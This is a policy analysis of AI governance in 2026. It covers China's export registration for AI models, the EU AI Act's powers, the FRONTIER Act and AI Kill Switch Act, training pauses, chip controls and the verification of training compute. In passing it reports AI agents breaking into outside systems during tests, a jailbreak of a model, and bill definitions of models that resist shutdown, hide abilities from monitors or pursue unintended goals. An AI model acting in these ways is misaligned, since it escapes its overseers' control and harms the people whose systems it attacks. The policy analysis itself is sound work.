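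The spokesperson's assurance about API access covered only restricted models. It is less clear whether a company could offer foreigners online access to a model banned from export.

### Registration and the first two companies

The ministries began asking companies for information without waiting for the final list. Since 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce has required exporters of the listed technologies to register before they transfer ownership abroad or license foreign use. Companies must also register if a foreign party is about to become the technology's owner or controller, which is close to what happened with Manus. Exports already under way must be registered too.

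A company has to name the foreign recipient and describe the technology, its intended use and its expected price. The announcement does not list safety tests among the main items. It also lets the ministry require registration in other cases by sending a notice. This gives officials some of the flexibility of an American is-informed letter, although the notice would require registration rather than a licence.

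The public could comment on the proposal until 15 November. Companies must comply with the registration requirement until the revised list takes effect, however long the ministries take to decide.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported the first completed registrations, by DeepSeek and MiniMax, on 22 October, less than a week after the announcement. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026) adds that MiniMax's registration covers some recent and forthcoming models, for both open release and licensing abroad. This suggests that developers can register a model before releasing it.

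English-language reports described this as permission. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) says that the companies "won state approval", and ChinaTechNews translates the post as saying that they "obtained" rights to release and license their models. The summary in 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) says only that the companies registered and then completed their open release and overseas licensing. The announcement itself describes a duty for companies to register, not a right for the ministry to refuse them. Still, a Chinese company would be unwise to go ahead if the ministry left its registration unfinished, so the difference between registration and approval may be small in practice.

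Foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models before it registered, as ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out, so the main gain for companies may be certainty about what is allowed. The founder of a start-up that sells to foreign businesses told 财联社 that small developers previously had to judge this for themselves, and had held back abroad as a result. An unnamed brokerage analyst said foreign customers had hesitated for similar reasons. Both have an interest in presenting the rules as good for business, but a clear procedure does help companies that want to obey the law.

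### How the Chinese and American choices differ

In June the US Commerce Department treated a foreigner's use of Fable 5 over the internet as requiring an export licence. China's commerce ministry proposes to treat such use as a service that export law doesn't cover. This is closer to the advice US officials had given cloud companies for years.

The American order cut off harmless users along with dangerous ones, whereas the Chinese proposal would let a foreign criminal use a restricted model through an API without any export official being involved. Only the developer's safeguards would be there to stop them. A foreign laboratory could also train its own model on the restricted model's answers. Chinese officials may not be very concerned about this while China's leading developers publish the weights of many of their best models.

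The Chinese approach makes more sense if the aim is to keep ownership of the technology in China. API access brings in foreign money and users while the developer keeps the weights. The sale of Manus would have given a foreign company both the technology and the people who built it.

China has also been more open than the United States about its criteria. Companies can read China's thresholds and had a month to object to them, while the American threshold and review framework are secret. Hogue-Spears similarly contrasts China's published requirements with Washington's informal requests. But China published no decision on the first registrations, which the public learned about from a social media account.

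### Security, bargaining power or support for open models

Officials explain the proposal mainly as a security measure. The spokesperson said it would help keep AI under human control and was not aimed at any country. The entries on malicious code and software flaws fit this explanation, but much of the rest of the list does not. For example, the same announcement covers 12 solar technologies, which have no bearing on human control of AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who defend the list partly as a way to stop core technologies from leaving the country. They note that China used to rely on foreign technology and now exports its own.

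荣 sees the list as a source of bargaining power. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and the list gives Beijing something to offer or withhold in talks about AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also connects the proposal to competition with Washington. But Beijing would give up much of that bargaining power, because foreigners could still use Chinese models online and download the open ones. The entries on chip design and large computing clusters would be more useful in a negotiation, since companies don't usually publish that technology.

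Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, presented the list as support for openness within clear limits. It observed that the commerce ministry had given more detail on what it would not control than on what it would. It also contrasted the proposal with the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, and wrote that "China did not take this path". The account could be expected to praise the policy, but the automatic licences and quick registrations are consistent with its description.

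The Chinese government probably wants both openness and control and has not decided what to do when they conflict. Webster (2026) argues this in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, drawing on a speech Xi Jinping gave in July. Xi praised open source, which some listeners took as a promise to keep releasing weights, but he also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Open models have brought Chinese companies foreign users and investors, and they undercut expensive American products. Webster is certain that the government could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, so the fact that it did not stop DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3 suggests that officials found the risk acceptable.

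Webster thinks Beijing is unlikely to end open releases to stop dissidents using the models to organise, though people often suggest it will. Webster's reasons are that the state already monitors the platforms where dissidents would have to reach people, and that running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. A cyber threat to China's own systems is a more plausible reason for ending open releases. The analyst Mark Witzke told Shen (2026) that once open models approached the risks of Mythos, China might make the same calculation as the United States and find them too dangerous to release. If so, officials could start with the developers already on their register, but they would need to act before the models were published.

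### Moonshot's limits on Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot has tried to limit a model's hacking ability itself. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model on 23 October. If Anthropic is right that hacking ability grows out of general programming skill, this approach can only partly limit it.

Neither the filing rules nor the October proposal required Moonshot to do this. The proposal can't explain the decision, because a developer has to choose its training data long before release. The summer's talks with other companies may have influenced Moonshot, or it may have wanted to avoid blame for an attack.

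Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, while interim registration was in force. If the model used a listed technology, Moonshot would probably have had to register it first, as MiniMax did for its open releases. Registration would not have preserved the limit on hacking, since anyone with the weights, enough computing power and suitable data can retrain the model on the missing material.

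## Powers over models in statute: the EU AI Act and American bills

The American review framework is secret and China's export list is still a proposal, but the European Union has had a public statute on the most capable models since 2024. California and New York have passed narrower laws, and members of Congress have proposed letting federal officials suspend a model.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

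The EU AI Act puts some duties on everyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, such as publishing a summary of its training data. The duties are heavier for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission may hear about a model before its training ends, but the Act gives it no power to stop the training.

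Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to reduce any systemic risks. The developer must also protect the model and its hardware against intruders, and report serious incidents without undue delay. A company can show that it complies by following a code of practice that independent experts drew up in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused but has the same legal duties.

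The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Article 91 lets it demand documents and other information. If these don't show whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through an API or other means, including source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

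If a company refuses such a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined €1.2 billion. The company can respond before the Commission imposes a fine and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. Officials may start a "structured dialogue" with the company before making a request, and the Commission can make any safety measures the company offers legally binding. Anthropic's bargain with the Commerce Department in June was similar, but no statute set out what Commerce could ask for.

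Developers of new models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not use these powers until August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into compliance. As of early December 2026, the Commission seems not to have ordered the withdrawal of any leading model, since such an order would have been major news. It may have sent requests for information without announcing them.

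A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before it releases a model. In this respect the Act resembles EU law on toys or machinery, where manufacturers usually check their own products and officials can later take unsafe ones off the market. But under Article 93 officials can act because of what a model can do, before it has hurt anyone, and the company has to obey. Article 93 is therefore a form of access control, though officials will usually apply it after release.

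The Commission's reliance on acting after release is a serious weakness with open-weight models, because it can order a company to stop distributing the weights but can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded. The Act also mostly exempts models that a developer is still researching and has not put on the market. A withdrawal would apply only in the EU, so if a model were withdrawn because of its hacking ability, a criminal elsewhere could still use it against European hospitals while the hospitals' own technicians lost access to it.

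### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. They must tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent threat to the public.

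No California official can hold back a release, but SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company released a model above the level of risk it had promised not to exceed, the state attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million. This makes voluntary commitments somewhat firmer, but each company sets its own limit and can change it if it publishes a justification.

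New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's. The main remaining difference is New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

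Two days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Obernolte's office, describes it as a draft for comment before formal introduction. The draft ran to 269 pages and also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

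The draft's rules on frontier models mostly required disclosure and auditing. Developers would have had to publish safety reports before deploying new models, report accidents to CAISI, and accept audits by CAISI-licensed organisations. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports a penalty of $1 million per violation and industry complaints about the "aggressive auditing regime". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) adds that the draft set a revenue threshold of $500 million and would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours.

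On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as the core of the earlier draft without the sections that may have been included to win votes. The bill would require every developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish reports on new models and disclose critical incidents.

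Larger developers would have more duties. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to follow a published safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need continuing assessment by a licensed "independent verification organisation". This organisation would judge whether the company's safety measures are good enough for its models' expected benefits to outweigh their catastrophic risks.

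Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model without anyone's permission. But section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could limit an order to certain people, uses or means of access, or apply it only while particular safeguards were missing. An order would also cover modified versions of the model, and models trained largely on its answers after the order took effect.

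The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must have helped with a weapon in a way that was not publicly available, carried out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Help that anyone could find elsewhere does not count, unless the only other sources are general AI models. Anthropic's argument in June that rival models could find the same flaws would therefore not have been enough by itself to meet this exclusion.

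The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so arguably only the risk has to be present, and the disaster itself could be years away. A court might read the phrase more narrowly, but Congress could avoid the dispute by specifying how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

### How an emergency order would work

The secretary could first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger was too urgent to wait. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the government would have to share the information it relied on and show that the evidence supported the order.

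A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts. The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the judge could overturn it only on fairly narrow grounds, for example if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Each violation could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

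These rules are much better than the ones Anthropic faced in June, but they might not have helped it much, because Commerce's order lasted only 18 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order that short could remain provisional the whole time. During that period, courts could review it only on a claim that the statute itself was unconstitutional. Commerce would not have to publish the order, but Congress would receive a copy within three days.

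The bill would also make section 8 the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any restriction imposed another way. This seems to respond to the Anthropic order, but the protection depends on the government's stated reason. Lutnick cited the risk of foreign military intelligence getting the models, and a future secretary could give the same reason and deny relying on catastrophic risk. The right to sue also wouldn't help much against an informal request like the one OpenAI accepted for GPT-5.6, because a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government is unlikely to sue it.

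The compute threshold is a bigger problem. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Kaplan, reported that some Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The emergency power would not cover such models, however dangerous they were. Obernolte and Trahan's bill lets officials raise the threshold as technology changes but not lower it, even though lowering it would be more useful because training keeps getting more efficient.

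They also put a new under secretary of commerce for AI security in charge of running most of the system. The bill creates this position in its list of definitions, which the forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises. The under secretary would have 180 days to write rules for safety frameworks and for licensing assessors, yet the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) mentions no money or staff for the work.

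The bill divides responsibility for AI between Washington and the states, roughly along the line between controlling frontier development and regulating use. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports, and the summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States could still regulate how businesses and individuals use AI. If Congress passed the bill but the federal office then had no staff, frontier developers would have little supervision.

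### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require companies to be able to cut off users, stop a model from answering and shut it down. It covers systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at market prices, if the company sells access to them and earned at least $500 million from them the year before. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold in dollars would miss increasingly capable models, but the bill would require officials to update the definitions every year.

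The homeland security secretary, acting through CISA, could order a company to use these controls once a "covered incident" occurred. Such incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitor, pursuing a goal nobody intended, or unintentionally killing at least ten people or causing $100 million in damage. The Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Fable 5 would probably not have qualified, because it only showed what someone might do with the model.

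In an August article, Rep. Lieu's office used the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to argue for the bill. Yet the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the models were being tested when they broke into other companies' systems. The government could argue that an attack on an outside company's computers is no longer part of a test. That reading is sensible, but Lieu and Moran could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to the bill.

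A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and could treat five days without a reply as a refusal. It could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The order would stay in force while the secretary considered the request. A company could get to court sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, but an order it did not challenge could last indefinitely because it would have no expiry date.

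| | EU AI Act, Article 93 | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Commission considers a measure necessary and appropriate | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened |
| Who decides | European Commission | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary, through CISA |
| Strongest remedy | Withdrawal or recall from the EU market | Suspension of development, release or internal use | Shutdown |
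| Time limit | None in the article | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | None |
| Appeal | EU Court of Justice | Hearing at Commerce, then district court after a final order | Petition to the secretary; federal appeals court |
| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million a day |
| Status | In force | Introduced | Introduced |

Neither American bill seems likely to pass this year. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing models during tests. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending in committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that no AI bill had reached the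 House floor.

Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats take over the majority that month, and the industry group Chamber of Progress has already asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Both bills have sponsors from each party, which should help them survive the change of majority.

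### Remedies between inaction and shutdown

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the Anthropic episode went badly because the government had no standard way to check a security claim and no proportionate remedy if the claim was true. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed his researchers' findings to the treasury secretary, and Lutnick sent his letter within about 24 hours. Even if the findings were sound, officials took one technology company's word over another's.

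Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of AI models, with its own emergency powers and protection against industry influence. Allied countries could recognise its findings. One objection is that companies or politicians would capture the agency. Rasser replies that the present arrangement already amounts to capture, because officials act on companies' private, unvalidated claims. This is a good reply to people who prefer that arrangement, but it doesn't show that the new agency would stay independent for long.

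Both bills would allow milder remedies than a shutdown. Homeland security officials would have to consider slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving its users to an earlier version. Commerce could have used powers like these in June to order Anthropic to block the Amazon technique and leave the rest of Fable 5 running. Anthropic trained a new classifier that did much the same thing. But a narrow remedy works only if officials understand the problem well enough to specify it, and they may not understand it that well if they have only a few hours and one company's report.

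Two papers give reasons for officials to do their own testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that because no independent market for AI assessment exists yet, the government should do the work first and hand it over gradually, if at all. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

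The institute was commenting on a proposal for mandatory CAISI tests before release. Under that proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI had not finished testing by a deadline. Understaffing at CAISI would therefore let developers release models before testing was complete. Without a deadline, understaffing would delay releases indefinitely, which is probably worse for a company and for the people who could have used its model safely.

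Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) proposes making review mandatory only for hacking ability, because testers can check fairly objectively whether a model has exploited a flaw but have much more trouble judging whether it would help somebody build a biological weapon. The article also argues that a voluntary review cannot bind a developer that is reckless or changes its mind. However, a successful exploit shows only what the model can do, and deciding how much hacking ability is too much is still a subjective judgement.

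Conner, at the Center for American Progress, proposes disclosure, court review and congressional override that would apply whichever law the government used, and would also cover open-weight models. Applying these safeguards under any law would close the gap in the FRONTIER Act that lets officials escape its safeguards by giving another reason for acting.

The override is hard to design. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision without passing a law, which the president can veto. An override would therefore usually need two-thirds of both chambers. Congress could instead make all restrictions expire after a few months unless it voted to extend them. The FRONTIER Act's orders also expire, but the secretary can renew them without a vote.

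### Constitutional limits

A licensing law would face a First Amendment challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption exports, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Model weights are a harder case because people don't exchange ideas by reading billions of numbers. Model answers look more like speech, but in 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

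If a court did treat a model as speech, requiring permission to publish it would be a prior restraint, a ban imposed before anyone has spoken. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a censor to act quickly, go promptly to court and prove that the film was unprotected. The FRONTIER Act would fit these rules badly, because a provisional order could last 45 days before ordinary court review, and the company would have to bring the case.

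The government would answer that it was regulating what a model does. Courts are more lenient with such rules if they serve an important interest unrelated to the message and restrict no more speech than necessary. A limit on a model's ability to break into computers has a fair chance of passing that test, but a demand for politically acceptable answers would have very little. Conner fears that officials could secretly make such demands a condition of release.

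In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court held, under the major questions doctrine, that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it makes decisions of great economic and political importance. This requirement threatens officials who stretch export law to cover chatbots much more than it threatens a statute that expressly lets them suspend a model. Of the constitutional arguments, it is the one Congress can most easily address by legislating.

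### The case against new powers

Some critics think the government needs limits more than new powers. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that few clear rules restrain officials who want to punish an AI company, and that this endangers constitutionally protected expression. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this worry hard to dismiss. A new statute could increase the danger by giving a hostile administration a stronger legal basis for punishing companies.

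A well-written statute could also restrain officials who now improvise, but the FRONTIER Act leaves the commerce secretary wide discretion. The secretary must consult the new under secretary for AI security but can ignore the advice. The bill requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the secretary has already published methods for such assessments, so a secretary who never publishes any would not have to produce one.

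## Powers to delay or stop the training of new models

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a government stopping a company from training a model because of what the model might be able to do, and almost no law would allow it. The EU gets notice of large training runs but can't stop them, and the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model's development is only proposed.

Regulators have sometimes stopped companies from training on particular data. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI, and lifted the ban the next month after Meta promised to inform users and let them object. This was a privacy measure rather than a control on whether the model could exist, because Meta could still have trained it on other data.

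The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were voluntary, and either company could end its pause whenever it liked. Sam Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Anthropic later postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. No security incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

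### Chip export controls

Export controls on chips are the only established way to limit what others can build. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. This limits how many good chips a Chinese company has, and so how much computing it can do in a given time. American officials still don't see the company's training plans and can't forbid a particular training run.

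Nvidia's H100, a chip that American developers have used widely since 2023, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run gets 40% of that speed, the number of chip-days needed for 10²⁶ FLOP is:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million

A company with 30,000 of these chips could finish in about 97 days. With 3,000 it would need more than two and a half years, and the model would be obsolete before it was ready. A shortage of chips also leaves the company with less computing power for experiments and for serving customers.

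Evidence that the controls work is mostly indirect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. But the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that DeepSeek trained a strong model on only 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules. The US Commerce Department extended the controls to the H800 in October 2023.

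Smuggling also weakens the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s in one data centre, they could do the 10²⁶ run in about three weeks, but smuggled chips are probably spread among many buyers.

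American policy has also been inconsistent. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, an improved H100, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Export controls on chips might explain this lead, or American companies might be ahead because they started earlier and had more money. Nobody can observe how China's AI industry would have developed with free access to chips, so the size of the controls' effect is unknown. Amodei wants tighter controls, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) names three bills he supports. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips, which would make smuggling easier to detect.

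### Amodei's plan for a law on training

Chip controls don't restrict American developers. In two essays, Amodei has asked Congress for a law that would. In the first, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI was advancing much faster because it increasingly helped build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of AI agents that behaved as badly as the ones that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

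Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two would now be useful. This is a reasonable answer to people who ask what a delay would achieve, but it holds only if companies spend the time on safety research.

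The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), outlines the law. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that the law would cover internal models because they can go wrong or be stolen just as easily as released ones. Companies would disclose serious incidents and give the sensitive details to regulators or independent evaluators.

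Outside evaluators would work inside each laboratory with access similar to an employee's, and check that its safety practices worked as the company described. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. But *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) also points out that AI evaluators can warn a company but can't stop it. It adds that banking supervision also began by agreement and became binding only later, so a voluntary start may still have value.

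Amodei's plan would let the government block a model's release or a training run after testing. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for biological, cyber and other national security risks, and for signs that people could lose control of them. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secret.

The plan would also block the training or deployment of models that reached set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. In September Amodei also considered limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds because they give companies a reason to make models safer. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train, since an agency could act without an imminent danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, an agency could act only if the danger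 were imminent.

An agency could judge a model before training starts by testing the previous one and forecasting the new one's abilities. It could also test copies of the new model saved partway through training and stop the run if they crossed a threshold. These tests give better evidence than a forecast, but by then the company has a partly trained model that it could misuse or that someone could steal. The tests could also miss abilities that appear only later in training.

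Amodei says that stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the technology's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first.

### How much a waiting period would slow progress

Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one, which would give people time to study the new model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Its staff can still use the model for safety and security work during that time, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Anthropic describes its voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

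Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. These delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

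If the new model would speed up research by 20% compared with the old one, a 60-day wait sets the company back only ten days, because in that time it does work that would have taken 50 days with the new model. The loss grows if each new model is a bigger improvement, and it recurs with every generation. Gould and Bostock's figures depend on a speculative forecast, but their explanation is convincing. A waiting period alone seems unlikely to provide the year or two that Amodei hopes for, though it could still help researchers find a fault before a model influences its successor.

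A California bill would combine a waiting period with a limit on compute. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Analyzing SB 27* that Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 8 December. It would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. From April 2027, they could use only a set percentage of their compute for that research, including training, experiments and running AI agents.

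The bill's waiting period would start when a model's weights last changed. Until it ended, the company could train and test the model, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier research. Each update would restart the wait, so a company could not wait once and then avoid a second wait after a large update. But this might also discourage small, useful updates. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors.

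### Preparing to slow down, or banning superintelligence

Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from an open letter that employees of AI companies published on 28 July. More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, signed the letter, which set no limit and was not binding. They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) explains that they were asking for the means to slow down if necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company and said it hoped to contribute to government-led work.

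OpenAI made a different proposal the day Amodei's second essay appeared. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved. As Reece (2026) explains in *Today's AI safety posts*, Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman are more concerned with how much smarter than people it should become. Parekh notes that OpenAI's plan gives the government no role and includes no enforcement, so a company could break the limit without legal consequences.

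In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers. The statement is one sentence long and doesn't explain how a regulator would recognise a forbidden training run.

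*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and require inspectors to monitor runs above 10²² FLOP. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The training cap is far below the compute used to train leading models in 2025, so the treaty would stop frontier training almost entirely. No government has adopted it.

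### Checking that companies obey

A government can easily find large training sites, but it will have a harder time telling what the chips are doing, because the same hardware can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests a way to check what a developer has trained. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a full log of the training run. An inspector would then read the records from a sample of chips and rerun short parts of the training to see whether the log was accurate. If the log left out a run, some of the records would not match it. The method requires inspectors to know where the chips are, because they cannot sample chips they don't know about.

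Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that frontier development can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify, report and audit. That is plausible for limits on large training runs, which leave physical evidence, but a waiting period leaves much less. An engineer who asks a new model to improve training code uses the same computers as a colleague who asks it to look for security flaws, and only the company's records show the difference. Enforcing Amodei's waiting period would therefore require his embedded evaluators, and they would need to see internal logs.

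More efficient training makes any fixed limit on training compute harder to enforce. A developer with 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If training became six times as efficient each year, after two years the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about 50 days. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research into better algorithms too. That would be much more intrusive than counting chips, because a researcher can work out an algorithm on a whiteboard.

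Rules that apply when a company releases a product also do not cover models that it uses only internally. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites an earlier report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Even unreleased, these models can help build their successors. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) points out that models used only internally remain largely outside formal regulation, and that the two Commerce Department bodies most likely to receive AI incident reports have no mandate to require them.

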